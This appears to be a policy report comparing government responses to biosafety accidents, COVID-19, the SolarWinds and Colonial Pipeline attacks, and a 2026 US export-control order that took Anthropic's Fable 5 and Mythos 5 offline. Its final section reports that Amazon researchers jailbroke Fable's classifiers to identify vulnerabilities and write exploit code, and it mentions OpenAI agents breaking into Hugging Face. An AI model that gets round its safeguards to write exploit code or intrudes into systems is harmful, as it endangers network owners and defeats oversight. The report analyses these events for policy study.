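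None of the 2014 accidents involved a gain-of-function experiment. Staff had failed to kill bacteria, mixed up samples and lost track of old vials. The CDC dealt with those failures more directly by closing the two laboratories and stopping shipments from its high-security laboratories for a time. The funding pause came from an existing campaign. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and other scientists had argued since the H5N1 dispute that making viruses more contagious was not worth the risk, and in July 2014 they called for such work to stop until someone had assessed it properly. In Kingdon's terms, the accidents supplied the problem and the campaigners had a solution ready. Near misses can therefore lead to substantial policy, but the policy may address a different danger from the one they revealed.

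The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017. From then on, a panel at the health department reviewed proposals for research that might create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen before the NIH could fund them. The panel reviewed only a handful of proposals in its first five years, and the department did not publish its members' names. Critics argued that the NIH referred too few projects to the panel. In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy, which was to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to COGR, an association of research universities.

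### The 2025 order and the rules that followed

On 5 May 2025, one day before the new policy was due to start, President Trump signed an order to replace it. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) required agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, and to suspend it elsewhere until they had new rules. The NIH began suspending projects that summer. The order set a 120-day deadline for the rules, but they came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

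The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that aims at, or has a substantial risk of, any of seven results. These include making a biological agent spread more easily, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, and re-creating an extinct one. The ban applies only if the research could seriously damage society. It covers any biological agent, whereas earlier policies relied heavily on lists of pathogens. An independent body must review borderline projects. Scientists whose work unexpectedly falls under the ban must stop at once and tell their funder within 24 hours. Scientists or institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

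The suspension took effect much faster than the review system meant to replace it. The NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged projects on hold until the NIH issued its guidance and the independent body was set up. These were due in October and November 2026, although another passage gives agencies until January 2027 to finish their guidance. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, counted 40 projects still on hold. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually curable.

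Scientists disagree about whether the policy is too strict or merely unclear. Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, told the reporters it could turn out too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to scare people away from infectious disease research altogether. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The tuberculosis projects support the complaint that the policy is too broad, because making a tuberculosis strain resistant to a drug could meet one of the seven criteria, even though most such work seems unlikely to start a pandemic.

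The policy's main gap, as in 1976, is research done without federal money. A footnote states that only a new law could stop this research everywhere in the United States. The 2025 order required a strategy for work without federal money within 180 days, but fourteen months later the policy included only a promise that a working group would "explore" measures. The policy goes somewhat further than the original guidelines, because an institution that takes any federal life sciences funding must now check all its research and report risky private projects each year. It only encourages companies with no such funding to do the same. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a bill that reached the full Senate in September 2025, would create a board that could block risky projects, but only federally funded ones.

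Conditions on funding work well when the government pays for most of a field, as the NIH did in the 1970s. Governments can also introduce and change them quickly, so each administration has rewritten them. They would have little effect on frontier AI, because private companies pay for most of that work.

### COVID-19 and its disputed origin

The virus that causes COVID-19 appeared in the Chinese city of Wuhan in late 2019. The WHO estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths, directly or indirectly, in 2020 and 2021. Governments closed schools, businesses and borders, and spent heavily on vaccines, which were available within a year. They have found it much harder to agree on how to prevent another pandemic, partly because they disagree about how this one began.

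One explanation for the origin of COVID-19 is that the virus passed to people from animals on sale at a Wuhan market. Many of the earliest known cases clustered around it, and swabs from its stalls contained genetic material from both the virus and animals that can catch it. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market. The other explanation is an accident at a laboratory, most likely the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied related viruses and had received some money from the US National Institutes of Health. No public evidence shows that the institute had this virus before the outbreak. China has not released data that could help settle the question.

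The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) states that a laboratory accident probably caused the pandemic. Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* rejects that claim in its headline. US intelligence agencies are split, and the CIA favours a laboratory origin with low confidence. In June 2025 a WHO expert group found that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but it would not rule out a laboratory origin without the missing Chinese data. The published evidence does favour a market origin, but "unsupported" is too strong for a theory that several intelligence agencies consider more likely.

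Governments acted despite the dispute over where COVID-19 came from, but each acted on the explanation it preferred. China banned the trade in wild animals for food in February 2020. The United States restricted gain-of-function research five years later, and would have had some reason to do so even if the virus came from a market. Neither measure became an international rule. After Chernobyl, by contrast, nobody disputed where the fallout had come from, so the talks could begin with what governments should do next time. Rivalry between the United States and China would have made a joint response to COVID-19 difficult anyway, and the dispute over the origin gave each country a way to blame the other.

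### New health regulations and the Pandemic Agreement

When COVID-19 emerged, countries were already bound by the International Health Regulations, which governments had revised in 2005 after an epidemic of SARS, a disease caused by a related virus. Under the regulations, a country must assess a worrying outbreak within 48 hours and then, if it could become an international emergency, notify the WHO within 24 hours. In December 2019 the WHO instead learned of the Wuhan outbreak from a local health notice online and had to ask China for details. The WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, but many governments did little until March. The regulations contained no penalty for reporting late or for ignoring an emergency declaration.

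Governments amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024. The WHO can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm, and each country must name an authority to carry out the rules. The amendments took effect in September 2025, except in countries that had rejected them, such as the United States. The regulations still include no penalties for countries that break them.

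In December 2021 the WHO's members also agreed to negotiate a new treaty, and they adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Much of the argument was about who gets vaccines. During the pandemic, rich countries had bought most of the early supply, and COVAX, an international scheme to share doses, delivered fewer than half of the two billion planned for 2021. Under the new agreement, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would give the WHO access to about a fifth of their vaccines, tests and treatments during a pandemic, and donate at least half of that share.

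The agreement has no means of enforcement, and it gives the WHO no power to order a country to change its laws, close its borders or vaccinate its people. Negotiators also left the details of the sharing system to an annex. Countries must adopt that annex before they can sign the agreement, which will take effect only after 60 of them ratify it. The United States, home to many of the largest drug companies, stopped taking part in the talks in January 2025 and left the WHO a year later.

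The Pandemic Agreement took more than three years to negotiate, far longer than the Chernobyl conventions, although the WHO was about as well placed to draft a treaty as the International Atomic Energy Agency had been. The nuclear conventions committed governments to little, but under the Pandemic Agreement they would give up part of their vaccine supply when their own voters most want it. Some writers infer from the slow negotiations that warning shots from AI will fail too, but this difference between the treaties weakens that inference.

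## The SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline cyberattacks

Several of the US agencies that now deal with AI incidents, including CISA, the FBI and the NSA, faced two large cyberattacks within months of each other. In December 2020 a security company discovered that Russian spies had entered government networks through an update to SolarWinds software. In May 2021 criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which then shut the country's largest fuel pipeline. Agencies that already had a suitable power used it within days or weeks. Congress passed a new reporting law in 2022, but it was still not in force in November 2026.

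### How a software update reached government networks

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the company's systems as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). The spies hid a backdoor, code that lets an intruder in remotely, inside genuine versions of Orion. SolarWinds released the affected versions between March and June 2020, and about 18,000 customers installed one, following the standard security advice to keep software up to date. The spies broke further into only a small share of these customers' networks, which the White House later counted as belonging to nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

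No government agency recognised the attack for about nine months. The Justice Department noticed suspicious traffic from one of its Orion servers in late May 2020 and had it investigated, but did not understand what it meant, Wired reported in 2023. The security company FireEye found the backdoor while investigating a breach of its own systems, and published its findings on 13 December 2020. That night CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect the affected versions of Orion immediately and to report back by noon the next day. CISA issued the order, *ED 21-01*, under a 2015 law that lets it give emergency orders about federal networks. It was only the fifth such order CISA had issued, Defense One (2020) reported. It did not cover the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or private companies' networks.

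Disconnecting Orion closed one way in, but CISA found that the spies had used others too. Investigators also struggled to work out what had happened, and the GAO found that agencies often shared information slowly and that some had not kept the data investigators needed. According to SC Media, 19 agencies did not report the hack as a "major incident", the category that triggers extra reporting. Two of them said the hackers had reached none of their systems or data, and 16 gave no reason. Many of the 19 probably had little to report, since the White House counted only nine breached agencies, but the rule still left each agency to judge whether an incident was major.

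### What Executive Order 14028 required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021, five months after the discovery of the SolarWinds hack and five days after the Colonial Pipeline shutdown. His staff had been drafting the order since the hack, so the pipeline attack mostly added urgency. *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), the order's text in the Federal Register, addresses three weaknesses that the SolarWinds hack had exposed.

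Some contracts stopped technology suppliers from telling investigators what they knew about an attack. Biden told officials to draft new contract terms that would require suppliers to keep relevant data, help with investigations and report incidents promptly, with the most severe reported within three days of detection.

The second weakness was in how companies build software. The Commerce Department's standards body had to publish guidance on secure development, including separating the systems that assemble a program from the rest of a company's network. Suppliers would have to attest that they followed the guidance, and agencies would eventually drop products that fell short.

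Federal networks were also poorly defended. Agencies got 180 days to encrypt their data and adopt multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Any agency that missed the deadline had to explain why in writing.

Biden could not order private companies to do any of this, so he relied on the government's power as a customer, much as the NIH had relied on its grants. This was slow because the order itself didn't change any contracts. The council that writes federal purchasing rules had to do that, and it didn't publish a draft of the incident reporting terms until October 2023. The terms were still not final when Biden left office in January 2025. That month he issued another order that would have required suppliers to send CISA evidence of secure development, but President Trump removed those requirements in a June 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025).

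### The Colonial Pipeline shutdown

The Colonial pipeline runs about 5,500 miles from Texas to New Jersey and supplies nearly half the fuel used on the East Coast. Early on 7 May 2021 an employee found a ransom note on a company computer. A criminal group called DarkSide had logged in with the password to an old remote-access account that had no multi-factor authentication. It had stolen data and locked some business systems. Nobody found evidence that the group had reached the equipment that runs the pipeline, but the company couldn't be sure, so it shut down the whole line within about an hour.

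Colonial paid a ransom of $4.4 million in bitcoin. The decryption tool it received was so slow that the company relied partly on its own backups. The pipeline restarted on 12 May and took several more days to return to normal. By then drivers across the Southeast had rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of petrol stations had run dry. Some of these were in Florida, which gets most of its fuel by sea, so panic buying made the shortage worse. In June the FBI recovered most of the bitcoin, but its price had fallen and the recovered coins were worth about $2.3 million.

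Colonial told the FBI about the attack on the first day but did not contact CISA, and no law required it to. The following week, CISA's acting director told senators that the agency had learned of the attack from the FBI and that he doubted Colonial would have contacted CISA otherwise.

That changed for pipelines within three weeks. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, is also responsible for pipeline security. Until then it had given pipeline owners only voluntary guidelines. A law passed after the September 2001 attacks lets the agency issue binding security directives without consulting the public first. Its first pipeline directive took effect on 28 May 2021 and applied to about 100 operators of critical pipelines. The operators had to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours, name a coordinator whom officials could reach at any time,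 and compare their defences with the voluntary guidelines within 30 days.

A second directive, issued on 20 July, required specific protections against ransomware, a plan for recovering from an attack and a review of each company's network design. Operators complained that some of the measures suited office computers better than pipeline equipment, which companies cannot easily switch off to update. A year later, while companies were still trying to comply, the TSA rewrote the directive to set goals and let companies choose how to meet them. It had already relaxed the reporting deadline from 12 hours to 24.

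### The law on reporting cyber incidents

The pipeline directives covered one industry. Senators from both parties wanted a general duty to report cyber incidents, and Congress debated several versions during 2021. One dispute was over who should receive the reports. The Justice Department objected that sending them to CISA would leave out the FBI. Congress left the measure out of a defence bill that December, then passed it after Russia invaded Ukraine and officials feared retaliation against American networks. Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) on 15 March 2022, ten months after the pipeline shutdown.

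Under CIRCIA, an organisation must report a serious cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Congress left CISA to define which organisations and incidents the duty covers. The agency's 2024 draft rule covers organisations in 16 sectors, such as energy, water, finance and information technology, if they are too large to count as small businesses. It also covers some organisations of any size, including certain hospitals and defence contractors. A security executive quoted by Poireault (2026), in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*, put the number of covered organisations at about 316,000.

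CISA will be able to subpoena an organisation that does not report and refer it to the Justice Department. In return, the law exempts reports from freedom of information requests and bars regulators from using them as evidence in enforcement actions. These protections do not cover the incident itself or answers that CISA obtains by subpoena. This is a milder form of the bargain in the nuclear industry, where INPO keeps its grades secret so that plant staff will be frank with its inspectors.

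None of these duties applies until CISA finishes the rule. The agency missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and later targets of May and September 2026. A shutdown of its parent department caused some of the delay, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Many companies had also asked CISA to cover fewer organisations and to match its rule to those of other agencies. The final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, when only civilian federal agencies had to report incidents to CISA (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). CIRCIA therefore did not yet require anyone to tell CISA when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. By then, California and New York had passed separate reporting laws written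 for AI.

CISA will also have fewer people to read the reports. About 1,000 workers had left the agency by September 2026, according to *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026).

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Executive Order 14028 also created the Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate major cyber incidents. Its model was the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and publishes what it learns so that other airlines can avoid the same mistakes. The review board began work in February 2022 with 15 members from federal agencies and private companies.

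Biden ordered the board to review the SolarWinds hack first, but it never did. The Department of Homeland Security, which ran the board, had it review a newly discovered flaw in widely used free software instead, saying others had already studied SolarWinds closely. The National Security Council had spent 60 days reviewing the government's response, but a council inside the White House is poorly placed to judge the government in public.

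The board's best-known report, published in April 2024, concerned Microsoft. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They forged proof that they were legitimate users with a digital key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and should have retired. Microsoft never established how they got the key. The State Department was the first to discover the intrusion, using detailed activity records that Microsoft charged extra for.

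The board concluded that the hack was preventable and blamed a series of errors by Microsoft. It called the company's security culture inadequate and criticised it for leaving an explanation of the hack on its website for months after realising it lacked evidence. Microsoft's president accepted responsibility for every problem in the report when he testified to Congress in June 2024, and the company tied part of its executives' pay to security. The report had no legal force but changed at least some of what Microsoft did, although the company also had government contracts to protect.

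The cyber board could not subpoena documents or witnesses, so it depended on companies to cooperate voluntarily, as Microsoft had. Like the transportation board, it also could not make anyone follow its recommendations. The more important difference was that it was less independent. The transportation board has full-time investigators and members whom the Senate confirms for fixed terms. The cyber board's members had other jobs, sometimes at competitors of the company under review, and the homeland security secretary chose the private members and could dismiss them.

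On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, the acting secretary of homeland security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board and all the department's other advisory committees. The official memo said this was to end "the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that had penetrated at least nine telecommunications companies. Because the dismissals covered every committee, it is less likely that the administration was targeting this inquiry, but they still stopped it. The inquiry was at an early stage, and a former member told Axios, in *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025), that any new members would probably have to start again. The FBI and CISA could still investigate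 the hackers, but neither routinely publishes a detailed account of what the victims did wrong.

The AI incidents of 2026 revived interest in such a board. In September Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, proposed a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). It would have subpoena power, its own technical staff and five Senate-confirmed members serving five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. It could investigate hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, as well as near misses, but it would not assign legal blame. Markey's proposal would fix most of the old board's weaknesses. In November members of both parties proposed a separate cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

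### Existing powers and new laws compared

The two attacks allow a fairly direct comparison, because officials responded to the same events with both kinds of measure.

| Measure | Legal basis | Event | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to disconnect Orion | 2015 law on federal networks | SolarWinds hack, public on 13 December 2020 | In force the same day |
| First pipeline directive | 2001 law on transport security | Pipeline shutdown, 7 May 2021 | In force after three weeks |
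| Reporting terms for federal technology suppliers | Executive order of 12 May 2021 | SolarWinds hack | Draft after more than two years, not final by January 2025 |
| Reporting by critical infrastructure | New law, signed 15 March 2022 | Both attacks | Not in force by 10 November 2026 |

Biden already had the power to sign the executive order, but its reporting terms stalled much as CIRCIA did, so using existing powers is not always faster than passing a new law. Both had to go through rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft, reads the comments and then revises it. CISA and the TSA could skip that step. They also had far fewer organisations to deal with, about 100 pipeline operators in the TSA's case against some 316,000 organisations under CIRCIA. CIRCIA was therefore delayed partly because its rule is much more ambitious, though that hardly explains four and a half years.

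Officials can also interpret an existing power too broadly. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their routine inspections of water systems, arguing that existing law covered it. Three states sued, a court suspended the requirement in July, and the agency withdrew it in October.

Measures that officials adopt quickly can be reversed just as quickly. Days before Biden left office, the Federal Communications Commission responded to Salt Typhoon by ruling that a 1994 wiretapping law required telecommunications companies to secure their networks. The commission, under new leadership, reversed that ruling in November 2025. CIRCIA has been slow to take effect, but only Congress can repeal it.

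## Claude Mythos and the US order that took two models offline

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and within hours the company withdrew its two most powerful models from customers worldwide. By comparison, the Transportation Security Administration took three weeks to impose new duties on pipeline operators after the Colonial Pipeline shutdown. Officials were reacting to what the models could do and to a report that users could get around the safeguards on one of them, not to a disaster the models had caused. Until that spring the Trump administration had mostly tried to remove rules on AI, and ten days before the letter the president had signed an order disclaiming any plan to license AI models.

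### Mythos Preview and the agencies that tested it

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, so the company did not release it to the public. Selected organisations got access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in critical software before attackers could use them. The National Security Agency was among them, according to SAN's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. The agency was reportedly also using Mythos for its own cyberattacks, with about six Anthropic engineers working inside the agency (Ferreira, 2026, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*).

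Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June that Mythos had needed only hours, not weeks, to break into nearly all of the government's classified systems. He said the claim came from General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA, and used it to argue for mandatory testing of models before release. Twelve days later, a US official gave the Associated Press a milder account, reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). Intelligence agencies had worked with Anthropic to test secure government systems, and Mythos had identified some vulnerabilities within hours, though that did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

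The official spoke anonymously and the NSA declined to comment, so neither version is easy to check. The difference matters because finding a flaw is only the first step of a break-in. But even the milder version would worry an agency that protects secret networks, because those networks should be among the government's best defended.

At first, the White House only made a request about the deployment of Mythos. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the request was not based on any law or stated threshold. Anthropic could have ignored it, at the risk of worsening an already poor relationship with the administration. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

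### The executive order of 2 June

Trump was due to sign a more formal arrangement on 21 May, at an Oval Office event with technology executives. He cancelled because he disliked the text, and told reporters he would do nothing that might get in the way of America's lead over China, PBS reported. The May draft would have let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before other partners got it. The order Trump signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days, according to Tech Policy Press.

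Much of the White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns ordinary cyber defence. CISA had 30 days to issue new directives for civilian federal networks and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. The attorney general was to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The Treasury secretary also had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, working with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. It is meant to stop organisations duplicating one another's searches for flaws, check that reported flaws are real, and decide which ones need patches first. Companies take part voluntarily. A clearinghouse like this is probably necessary if models find flaws faster than people can fix them, because a long unsorted list of flaws helps attackers more than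 defenders.

The provisions on frontier models had to be carried out within 60 days, by 1 August. Officials were to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". This left the main decision to an intelligence agency, while the Commerce Department, which houses the civilian testing centre, would only be consulted.

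Developers could voluntarily ask the government whether a model under development was covered, give officials access to it, and work with them to choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early. Under the text, the 30-day period runs before release to the trusted partners, not before public release as news reports often described it. The government could therefore have a model for much longer than 30 days before the public does.

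Under a clause in the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, Trump could not have created such a requirement without an existing or new statute, and courts would quickly have blocked any attempt to do so. The clause limits only that section, and a later section preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including one that the Commerce Department was about to use.

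### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable had classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitored each conversation and blocked requests that looked like preparation for a cyberattack. Before the release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private firms had helped Anthropic attack these safeguards for thousands of hours in total. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once.

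Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower method that got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the White House.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, said the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Politico also reported that the company had turned down requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

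Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs an export licence for a named activity. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the rulemaking that held up the cyber incident reporting law. Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic named no customers and required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

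"Foreign national" here meant anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The rule covered people in the United States on temporary visas, including some of Anthropic's employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane (2026). It had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including American customers, for whom the letter did not require a licence.

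In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls as head of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, answered questions about the letter before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said no such review took place before the letter and none was required. He would not confirm that Jassy had contacted the White House. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk.

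When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, Kessler pointed to Commerce's AI testing centre. Anthropic later wrote that researchers from the centre had tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Kessler could still be right, since strong safeguards can have a serious flaw. But the letter gave no details of the security concern, so Anthropic had to infer it from what officials said verbally and from a report it believed was the basis for the order.

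### Whether using a model counts as an export

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Commerce had cited two legal grounds. One was a regulation that lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The other was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

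In its briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it found no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreigner, regardless of nationality or occupation.

The harder problem for Commerce is that using a model over the internet may not count as an export. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But a Fable user only types requests and reads replies, and never sees the model's code or its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Commerce issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code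 is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

Commerce could reply that access can leak the technology through distillation, in which a rival company sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that this laborious copying looks similar to reverse-engineering ordinary software. Skilled engineers can reconstruct something like a program's source code from its machine-readable version, yet the deemed-export rule exempts that version.

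Another theory, from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they contained information needed to build cyberattack tools. Its weakness is that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular kinds of answer.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the legal framework at least plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay called it novel and uncertain. The Harvard essay deserves more weight on this point because Rozenshtein wrote the day before the letter became public and had to guess which provisions Commerce had used.

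The law probably supported Commerce on one group, the foreign employees at Anthropic who work directly with the weights. Rozenshtein pointed out that barring them could exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never need to decide whether access to a model is an export.

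### How the controls came off

The department lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it could provide Mythos 5 to a list of more than a hundred approved US companies and federal agencies, to their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable, the model with the stronger safeguards, stayed offline for a few more days, and on 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls.

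| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US organisations |
| 1 July | The general public | Approved US organisations, with more to follow |

Lutnick attached three conditions to the withdrawal, according to a copy of his letter described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could bring back the controls if the company broke its commitments or if circumstances changed.

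Anthropic had also trained a new classifier with the government's help. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also rejected harmless requests from programmers more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for the government's own research. Anthropic said some of this continued nearly two years of joint work, so it is hard to tell how much the government gained from the controls.

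Even after the withdrawal, Anthropic was not fully free to choose its customers. On 30 June it no longer needed a licence to give anyone access, but it was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners would get Mythos 5 back.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned an open launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, for 26 June. It showed the model to the government beforehand and then, at the government's request, released it only to a small group of partners whose names it shared with officials. The government sent no letter and required no licence. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of restricted release to become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer networks. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

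The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework on 1 August, the deadline in Trump's order. It did not publish the text, the names of the participating companies or the legal basis. The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). This is a large gap, but a voluntary American scheme could hardly close it, because several of the best open models are Chinese. When Anthropic repeated Amazon's tests on other models, China's Kimi K2.7 was among those that found the same flaws as Fable.

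On 1 September the campaign group Protect Democracy sued four departments and White House offices for documents about the framework. The group had filed a freedom of information request in August, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for Lawfare, listed things outsiders did not know, including which models it covers, who is allowed to read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

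The administration may have good reasons to keep its tests secret. If it published them, foreign governments would learn which abilities worry the NSA most, and developers could train models to pass the tests. These reasons do not apply to the procedure, the legal basis or the list of companies, and publishing those would not help anyone attack a network.

### The security case for the controls

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model, so only safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's abilities. Anthropic said Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. It had also said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. Then Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic did badly, reported that its researchers had got past the safeguards. Sacks called this the "operability of a cyber weapon".

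Officials had to decide whether to restrict the model before anyone knew how far the bypass could go. Restricting it over a trivial bypass would deprive customers of a few weeks of service, but waiting when the bypass was serious could let a foreign intelligence service use the model to find ways into banks and power grids, which nobody could undo. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. In June, the intelligence agencies of the United States and its closest allies warned that frontier AI could soon speed up cyberattacks.

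The administration also had few alternatives. Congress had not given any agency the power to stop the release of a dangerous model, and a new regulation could have taken years. According to Sacks, Anthropic had refused a request, so only an imperfect legal tool was left. The controls lasted 18 days. By the end, Fable had a better classifier and the government had earlier access to future models.

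Some of the administration's critics accept part of this argument. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. An article in Lawfare argues that export controls on a model like Mythos could be justifiable. Anthropic itself says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

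The weakest part of the security case is the evidence about the jailbreak. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also found that every model it tested, including its own small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one piece of exploit code. If that is right, attackers could still get everything they lost with Fable's withdrawal from other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the tests.

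More than a hundred cybersecurity specialists, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, took a similar view of Mythos models in general. In a letter asking the government to lift the order, they called the models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", the Associated Press reported. They added that the order took tools away from defenders while adversaries were advancing quickly. Their assessment of the models is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 as better than any other model. Both sides had reasons to describe it as they did, since Anthropic was promoting a product and the specialists wanted it back.

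Nationality was also a crude way to identify dangerous users. A hostile government can pay an American to open an account, and most foreigners who used Fable were ordinary customers. A licence requirement aimed at particular countries, or at the classifier's failures, would have matched the risk more closely, though Anthropic could not have checked users' locations perfectly either.

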